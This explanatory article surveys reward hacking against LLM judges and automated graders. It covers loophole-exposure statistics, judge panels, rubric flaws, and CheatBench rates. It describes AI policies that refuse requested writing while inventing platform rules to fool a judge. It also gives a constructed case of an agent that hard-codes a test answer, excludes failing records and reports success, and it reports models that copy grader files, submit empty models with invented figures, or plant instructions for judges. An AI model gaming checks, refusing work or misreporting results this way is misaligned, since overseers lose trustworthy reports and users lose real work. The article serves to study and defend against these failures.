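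Wahi points out that in the second case the judge had identified and described the relevant code. It misjudged the code's quality, so an instruction to pay closer attention would not have helped. An agent that writes code for such a judge can raise its score with neat names and comments, and gains little by fixing the leak.

The judge also ranked a cosmetic fault above a serious one. A contract clause contained an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict sided with the agent.

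In another case the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase, even though the reasoning was correct. The agent and the human reviewer agreed that a revenue target did not belong in a services agreement. The reviewer said it was the wrong type of contract for such a target, and the agent said the contractor couldn't control the outcome.

The semicolon and the missing phrase led to wrongful rejections, whereas the hacks described so far relied on false acceptances. Wrongful rejections also affect what an optimiser learns. Under GRPO, failing a good answer raises the relative scores of the others in its group. Similarly, in prompt optimisation, a prompt that tells the agent to look for stray punctuation will outscore one that tells it to concentrate on illegal terms. In Wahi's system, an optimiser learned to supply the phrases that the judge required.

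Wahi concludes that optimisation moves towards a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. This is true of consistent errors like these, but not of random errors like those in the arithmetic experiments.

The report is better evidence that such errors happen than of how often. Each example is a single incident, every model came from one proprietary family, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Leniency could be measured only on code, because the other suites recorded a pass or a fail and had no human score for comparison.

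### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy will exploit only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which weakness a policy would exploit first.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct mathematics. One is a lone opening brace, "{". Another is the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it, and several just claim that the answer is correct. The judges had the reference answer and still accepted these. The paper reports this weakness in small judges and in proprietary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.

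The predictor is called exposure. A policy can learn a trick only if it produces the trick by chance and the judge then rewards it, so exposure multiplies the two rates:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256). The policy's propensity, $\hat{p}$, is how often it produces the pattern before training. FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded uses of the pattern per step at the start of training.

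In one run, the policy exploited "{" first, at step 40. Testing only the judge would have suggested that "Thought process:" was the greater risk, because the judge accepted it on 86% of problems and "{" on 69%. But the policy wrote "{" in 2.46% of its responses and "Thought process:" in 0.66%. Exposure, which combines how often the policy writes a string with how often the judge accepts it, was therefore about 4.3 for "{" and 1.5 for "Thought process:".

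On its own, the small model in the study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the worthless strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

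The 36 main runs used seven judges. Each run trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Most runs used hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and 12 used easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Each evaluation measured the share of test responses that used a given pattern and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. The pattern counted as exploited once this share had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

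The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern the policy produced most often came first in only 2.

Exposure had a smaller advantage over the judge's acceptance rate in predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exploited patterns had higher exposure than unexploited ones in 97.4% of comparisons, and a higher acceptance rate in 93.7%. Testing the judge on its own therefore helps identify which patterns are dangerous, but it is much less useful for predicting which one the policy will exploit first.

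The judge's general accuracy did not indicate how easily it could be exploited. One judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. Yet the more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the less accurate one. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one.

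Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten further runs. In four runs, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might after discovering a loophole, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of them. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and exposure predicted correctly in all six.

### Where no hacking occurred

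The 24 main runs without exploitation include all 12 on easy problems. GRPO explains this fairly well. If the judge accepts a fraction $q$ of the eight answers to a problem, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, which gave an accepted answer an advantage of about 1.9. They accepted nearly two-thirds of the answers to easy problems, where the advantage was about 0.7. A trick that gets a reward is therefore reinforced more strongly on hard problems, where most other answers fail, than on easy ones, where honest answers usually pass. The hard and easy problems also came from a different mix of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

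No run with xVerify, a small model built to check answers, produced any hacking. xVerify accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. The three runs without planted patterns also showed no hacking, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread in any main run.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In the run where "{" passed the threshold first, "Thought process:" passed it ten steps later and had replaced "{" by step 300. Once the policy was writing "{" most of the time, exploits were competing mainly with each other, which favored the string that the judge accepted more often.

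The method also needs a list of patterns to look for. Auditing Su's judge for stray braces would not have revealed the exploit that used headers and invented context. That exploit appeared without being planted after about 400 steps, longer than any of these runs. The clean controls therefore show only that this small policy did not develop these particular exploits in 300 steps, not that an unseeded policy is safe.

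### Why asking the same judge again doesn't help

Taking the majority verdict of several judge calls reduces the number of wrong answers that pass by luck. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, a majority of five independent calls will accept it only about 6% of the time. But if the judge accepts another wrong answer 90% of the time, the majority will accept it about 99% of the time. Optimisation pushes a policy towards answers of the second kind because they earn reward most reliably, and voting makes that reward even more reliable.

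Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated votes from the same judge. A correlation of 1 would mean that every vote is wrong on exactly the same items. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons between two responses, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for judges from the Qwen3 family and about 0.7 for judges from the MiniMax family.

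The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small gain is weak evidence that the votes are correlated, because extra votes wouldn't help a judge that is wrong more than half the time even if they were independent. Stronger evidence is that a formula that assumed independent votes typically mispredicted the accuracy of these juries by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for one that allowed for correlation.

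Bias can itself make a judge consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reliability on repeated grading was above 0.95 even though they strongly favoured one position when comparing two responses. They showed each pair in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. A judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent, and repeating the comparison in the same order would never reveal that it had ignored the responses' content.

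## Whether a stronger judge or a better rubric solves it

If repeated votes from one judge add little, there is a good case for using a better judge. After months of collecting judge errors, Wahi still calls LLM judges the only scalable option for checking meaning, and kept one in the system built to contain those errors, where it reviews proposed changes to an agent's prompt. Suppose a change adds a limit on contract length. The limit may come from a published standard, or an optimiser may have added it because three failing test cases exceeded it. The rule could have the same wording in both cases, so a program that compares text can't tell them apart, and a person or model has to work out why the rule is there.

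Better judges are also harder to fool. In experiments on school mathematics, Wang trained small models on the verdicts of judges that had no reference answers. The table gives the results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which solved 33% of new problems before this training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
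|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Within the Qwen family, a larger judge helped a lot. The smallest judge came to accept almost everything while the policy lost its ability to do the task, whereas training with the largest did not make the policy worse. But even the largest came to accept nearly half of all wrong answers, about three times its initial rate. Size is also a poor guide across families, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

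A judge that is more capable than the policy doesn't seem to be enough. The 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over a 1.5B policy, yet the 0.5B policy fooled its judge about 3.5 times sooner. Wang had only 12 pairings of policy and judge, too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead.

Gupta and Joshi's survey also suggests that the choice of judge matters. On one mathematics benchmark, an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. One model trained to score mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In another study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

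### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Rubric-based training can go wrong when the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. It can also go wrong when the rubric leaves out something important, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures judge failure and rubric failure separately.

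One study used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Each subject had two training runs, one judged by GPT-4o-mini and the other by the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses against the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training. On responses from the model before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

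Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of these new credits was wrong:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_c w_c N_c U_c}{\sum_c w_c N_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$, $N_c$ is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and $U_c$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit and 0 otherwise. If the new credits weigh 10 in total and the panel unanimously rejects 4 of that weight, the rate is 40%. This is a cautious estimate, because a credit that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as wrong.

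With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it showed no upward trend and stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The medical runs with a weak judge gave much the same result when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters.

These percentages cover only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's total score was false. The rate can also rise because real improvements become rarer, even if the number of false credits stays the same. In either case, the training score has become a worse guide to progress. HealthBench, which was independent of both the training judge and the panel, showed the same difference between the medical runs. The run trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter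 of its gain by step 450. The run trained with the strong judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the judges were wrong in each of 53,447 cases where they gave undeserved credit, then grouped the descriptions. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when the response met only some of them. For example, the response might name a drug but leave out the required dose. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted content that was related to the criterion but didn't match it.

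The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, but the mix of error types was nearly identical for both and barely changed during training. A policy that learns to touch on each topic in a rubric without fully covering it could therefore raise its score with either judge.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

The panel is expensive because it requires three calls to frontier models for every criterion and response. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a diagnostic, the self-internalization gap, that uses only the policy's own probabilities. A model that has learned the rubrics' criteria should write much the same response whether or not it is given the rubric.

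At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test questions. They then calculate how likely the policy was to write each response with the rubric in the prompt, and how likely it would have been to write the same response without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right)$$

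where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, a token being a word or part of a word. If $\ell$ is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, then $\Delta$ is −0.3. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these responses with the rubric in view. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write that way unprompted.

In all four runs the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training. In every run, the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so the team had no reason to stop earlier based on that score.

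This diagnostic requires access to the policy's probabilities, and it doesn't show whether the rubric measures the right things. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing to the end even though the responses were getting worse in ways that the rubrics mostly didn't measure.

### When the rubric is the problem

Under the strong judge, the panel's rubric scores rose along with the training scores, so the medical model appeared to have improved. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the panel compare the trained model's responses with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without one.

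The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on five qualities without using the rubric. The trained model's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

This is probably because the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. In a sample of 500 rubrics, criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check correctness or require something to be absent carried only 8.6%. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the presence criteria to 42.5%, but slipped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the other group. Its responses became much longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

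The stronger judge reduced the harm. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. But even in science, the model trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model when the panel had no rubric.

The explanation based on the rubrics' weights rests only on a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline went away. They also ran each configuration only once. The panel's members are models too, and if they undervalue thorough answers, their preferences would exaggerate the decline. They agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but that comparison covered individual criteria, not overall preferences. But a preference for short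 answers would not explain the extra false claims.

An accurate judge can't reveal a flaw in the rubric by applying the rubric more carefully. The clean judge in the CHERRL experiment also scored responses against a rubric, so it would have missed a decline caused by a flaw in that rubric.

### Judges that reason before they score

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the rubric experiment, can be fooled. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used it as the reference judge, in place of the people who would ideally do the judging. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Each Qwen3 judge then supplied the rewards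 for training three small policies.

Every policy trained on a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it, whether the judge had 1.7 or 14 billion parameters. The training judge's scores approached the maximum while the reference judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking but didn't prevent it, and the reference judge's scores peaked higher before falling.

Better rubrics didn't prevent reward hacking either. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a specific rubric for each request, and the 14B judge used these rubrics both during its own training and when it supplied rewards. Its agreement with the reference judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still hacked it.

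The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with them also kept scoring higher under the reference judge, slowly at first and then very quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers then read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B judge.

One user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success. The policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade it to write text. It then added material that looked as if it came from outside its response, including a statement that the refusal was correct and a made-up rule banning exactly what the user had requested. GPT-OSS-120B treated the rule as genuine, concluded that refusing was correct, and gave the response 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples the researchers inspected.

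The degradation was silent even with the independent check in place. A team relying on GPT-OSS-120B to catch problems would have seen steady improvement in a model that had stopped doing the work. The judge's reasoning didn't help because it started from a false statement from the policy.

The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. Another Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. OpenAI's much more capable o3 scored 92.4% and 86.8%. The second policy had learned to add requirements that the user never made but that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as real and prefer that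 response.

The reasoning judges may have led policies to this strategy because they had inherited the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the reference scores alone, the policies hacked those judges and did badly under the reference judge. On a fixed set of responses, an 8B judge trained this way agreed with the reference judge almost exactly as much (85.99) as the 4B judge that had learned from the reference judge's reasoning (85.94), but the two produced opposite results when used to train policies.

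GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the Arena-Hard scores don't show how well the same strategies would work on another company's judge. The Qwen policies trained in these experiments also scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models.

### Repairing a judge by rewriting its instructions

Liu and colleagues revised the reference judge's prompt several times, even adding rules aimed at this specific trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. Wahi had similar trouble with a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. The table shows six rounds of work on that judge, using 54 directories of source code. Exact agreement is the share of directories where the judge's score equals the reference label, and the average error is in rating points.

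| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification instructions | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

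Four rounds of changes to the rubric and the verification instructions did not improve exact agreement. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and only moved the judge's rationale before its score. A language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that has already written "4" tends to defend that score in its rationale. If the rationale comes first, the score can depend on it.

Wahi concludes that constraining the output works better than adding advice to the rubric, because the judge can ignore advice. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is limited. Across 54 directories, exact matches rose from 23 (42.6%) in the previous round to 28 (51.9%), only three more than with the original rubric. Each figure comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged test usually changed the result by no more than one case.

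Wahi had earlier tuned the judge's prompt on 15 directories until it matched the human scores on 80% of them, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% on the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt fit those 15 directories but not how the engineers scored code in general.

Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of their scores on average labelled the other 39. If the engineers' 15 directories were also the tuning subset, as the description suggests, the judge matched about 12 of the 15 human labels and 16 of the 39 model-generated ones, so some of the drop could come from errors in the model's labels. For most of the set, the six rounds measured agreement with another model, so it is hard to say how much closer the judge came to human opinion.

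Retraining a judge on known tricks has worked better than instructing it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers searched for short strings that made judges accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned a judge on them. The average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. But a fresh search found new strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Retraining is worth doing, but it closes only the loopholes that developers have found.

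### What a panel of judges adds

Different models might make different mistakes, and a vote among them would then cancel many errors that repeated votes from one judge don't. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of short texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli had labels from 100 people and used the most common one as the reference.

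The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% on one and 88.7% against 91.2% on the other.

Kohli expresses the overlap between judges as a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. If the errors were unrelated, $\bar{\phi}$ would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives

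$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/0.391$, or about 2.6 votes.

If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but with independent errors this would be expected on fewer than one. When all nine chose the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, so unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it looks. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors, even when these methods could use the correct answers.

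Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly unfair to panels, since a team without reference labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so the panel beat a typical member by 4.5 points. People also disagree on many of the pairs, and judges could fail together simply because an item is hard, but Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main dataset to shared difficulty. Still, classifying short texts is very different from reviewing an agent's work. In the closest test, the judges compared pairs of chatbot responses, and the panel again had about two effective votes.

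Whether panels resist a policy training against them is an open question. Gupta and Joshi cite another method of combining judges, which accounts for correlations between them. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two worthless answers that fool individual judges. But nobody had tested either that method or Kohli's panel as a source of training rewards.

Shared errors could also make the rubric experiment's panel less reliable. Its three models come from different companies, which is better than using one model, but if they share a weakness with the training judge, they will confirm credit it gave wrongly, and the reported exploitation rates will be too low.

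### Which failures a better judge removes

The best-supported benefit of a stronger judge is that it misapplies criteria less often. In the rubric experiment, the stronger judge cut wrong credits about sevenfold and kept the exploitation rate from climbing. For a team training on a weak judge, switching to a stronger one is probably the most useful change, but a judge that looks accurate on ordinary responses may not hold up in training. Gupta and Joshi mention a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker, yet using it to supply the rewards improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

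Fixing missing criteria requires a better rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for policies trained on rubrics written with them. More weight on correctness and brevity might also have prevented some of the decline in the medical model. But rubric writers can't anticipate everything a policy might do, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, even request-specific rubrics from the reference judge didn't stop the hacking.

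A stronger judge also doesn't protect against errors it shares with whatever checks it. The reasoning judges and their reference judge approved the same false refusals, and Kohli's nine judges often failed on the same items. Adding another language model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ, and a team can measure that difference only with reference labels from some other source.

A judge that is good enough for one agent may also be too lenient for a stronger replacement. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey had a judge grade increasingly capable models without reference answers. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17%, because stronger models make more convincing mistakes.

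Finally, even a much better judge can't confirm that a refund went through if it doesn't receive the company's records.

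## How tool-using agents game tests and graders

A grader with access to the company's records could check the refund directly. Coding agents are usually graded this way, by a program that runs their code and compares the results with the expected ones. Confident wording and neat formatting don't affect such a test. But an agent with tools can read and write files, which may include the test itself.

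Most of the policies described so far could only write an answer to be scored. An agent with tools can also look for the expected results, skip work that nobody checks, or change what the grader reads.

### A constructed example

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair the function that calculates late fees, which are 2% of the unpaid balance for each month overdue. The company shows the agent three tests and tells it to replay all of last year's invoices through the new code before submitting. The company's grader accepts the work if the tests pass and the replay's results file lists no failures.

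The agent's first version passes two tests. The third test uses a €400 invoice that is three months overdue, on which the customer still owes €190. The code charges the fee on the full amount and returns €24.00. The agent finds the expected answer, €11.40, in a nearby folder that contains a file of expected fees from an earlier run. It adds a condition that returns €11.40 for an invoice with exactly those details, and the test passes.

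A full replay would take an hour and the agent has ten minutes left, so it replays the first 50 invoices. Six come out wrong, all of them partly paid. The agent changes a setting to exclude invoices with "incomplete payment data" and runs the replay again. It writes in its final report, "Fixed the late-fee calculation. All tests pass and the replay shows no failures."

Good programmers also read nearby files, handle special cases, start with a sample when a full run is slow, and exclude bad records. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps could easily approve it. The second sentence of the report is true, but the function still overcharges everyone who has paid part of an invoice.

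An LLM judge given only the report and the results file would find that they agree. If it also had the code, it might detect the odd condition, but Wahi found that detecting a flaw doesn't guarantee a low score.

### Six kinds of exploit

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, sorts agents' exploits into six categories:

- leakage, where the agent takes answers from information that lies near the task but isn't part of it, like the file of expected fees
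- special-casing, where it writes code for the particular cases in the visible checks
- sequence manipulation, where it skips a required step or makes up that step's output
- tampering, where it changes the code or settings that determine the score
- proxy gaming, where its output satisfies a shallow automatic check but lacks the content that the check is meant to ensure
- denial of evaluation, where it disrupts the grading, for instance by causing a timeout, to avoid a bad score

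One of Thaman's tasks was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found an index meant for the grader in a nearby folder and copied the answers in two calls. When o3 could not access that folder, it did the work properly.

In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions, saw that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with invented performance figures. The submission passed every automatic check in the workspace. In its reasoning, the agent described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short.

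The invented figures are a hack on any definition. The copied records are harder to classify. They were correct, so they are not a hack under the threshold definition from Beigi and colleagues. But they still make the score misleading, because readers would take it as evidence that the agent can search logs, and the next log may not have an index.

### Exploit rates for 13 models

Thaman tested 13 models on four families of tasks: data processing, log analysis, speeding up programs, and rebuilding damaged records. Each family has six steps, which an agent can do separately or in a chain where later steps use earlier results. The prompt told the agent to complete the task and save its output but did not mention cheating or monitoring. According to Thaman, the environment contained no planted exploits and followed common practice, such as keeping grading files where agents can read them.

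A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the answers on hidden data. Separately, fixed rules searched each run's log for exploits. Thaman agreed with the rules on 47 of 50 flagged runs checked by hand and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged runs.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The harder variants offer the same shortcuts, but an honest solution takes a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12.

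| Model | Task success | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

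Task success is a poor measure of an agent's conduct. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 score less than a point apart on task success, but o3 used an exploit in more than a tenth of its evaluations, while Opus 4.5 never used one.

The two DeepSeek models provide the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was more than 20 times as high as V3's overall, and it was higher in every task family.

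This is good evidence that something in the later training matters, but it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because the two training programmes also differed in other ways. Thaman likewise finds that among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, those trained mainly for reasoning exploited more, but these models also differ in ability and training data. Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably produce an agent that exploits its tests, since developers also use it on the Claude 4.5 models, as one part of a broader programme.

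The smallest rates deserve little weight. Each family had ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would be about 1.7% of the steps. The paper gives V3 a rate of 0.4% in one family, which can't be a simple share of those steps. Thaman also warns against ranking models whose confidence intervals overlap.

Exploit rates rose for all 13 models on the harder variants, which fits the idea that shortcuts become more attractive as doing the task properly takes more work. Rates also rose with chain length and jumped at five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks on data the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer confirm its own work. Longer chains would raise the rate anyway, because each chain counts as a single case and offers more opportunities to exploit, but that alone would produce a gradual rise rather than a jump.

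### Why CheatBench's rates are so much higher

Current models cheat far more often on *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that covers mathematical research, professional knowledge work, coding, visual tasks and other areas. According to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026), the researchers planted something in every scenario that could lead the agent to a ready-made answer, and the instructions did not expressly forbid using it.

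In one scenario, a Claude Opus model had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file in its next action.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Infobae reported earlier results that ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. A single model's rate can also vary widely by task. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of certain game tasks and 100% of knowledge-work tasks, so its overall rate depends heavily on the mix.

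*CheatBench* includes a tempting shortcut in every scenario, while agents on Thaman's benchmark had only the shortcuts they could find in an ordinary workspace. The difference between Claude Opus 4.5's 0% on Thaman's benchmark and Opus 5.5's 11% on *CheatBench* therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models became less honest.

The two benchmarks also count differently. Thaman counts each step or chain. For software engineering, *CheatBench* counts each task once, and marks it as cheating if any recorded attempt cheats. This can make a large difference. If an agent cheats in 13.9% of independent attempts and makes five attempts at each task, the share of tasks with at least one cheat is

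$$1 - (1 - 0.139)^5 \approx 0.53$$

So the same behaviour could produce a rate of 14% or 53%.

Results can differ this much even on one benchmark. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, looked for runs where an agent had solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. It found three for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, or about 0.3% of all logs. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models on a subset of the same challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The two studies tested different sets of models and defined cheating differently. CAISI's percentage also counts unsuccessful runs in the total, while the paper's does not.

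For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across studies when a difference in method changed what the numbers measured. *CheatBench* cautions that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planted.

### Graders that accept no work at all

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the graders of eight AI benchmarks instead of the agents. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's automated attacker solved no tasks but scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of the eight. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests how well agents operate desktop software.

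*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later extended the audit to ten benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and produced near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. Many of the flaws are basic. Some benchmarks leave reference answers where the agent can reach them, and others run the agent and the grader in the same environment. Some graders execute material that the agent wrote, and some LLM judges read the agent's output with no protection against instructions hidden in it.

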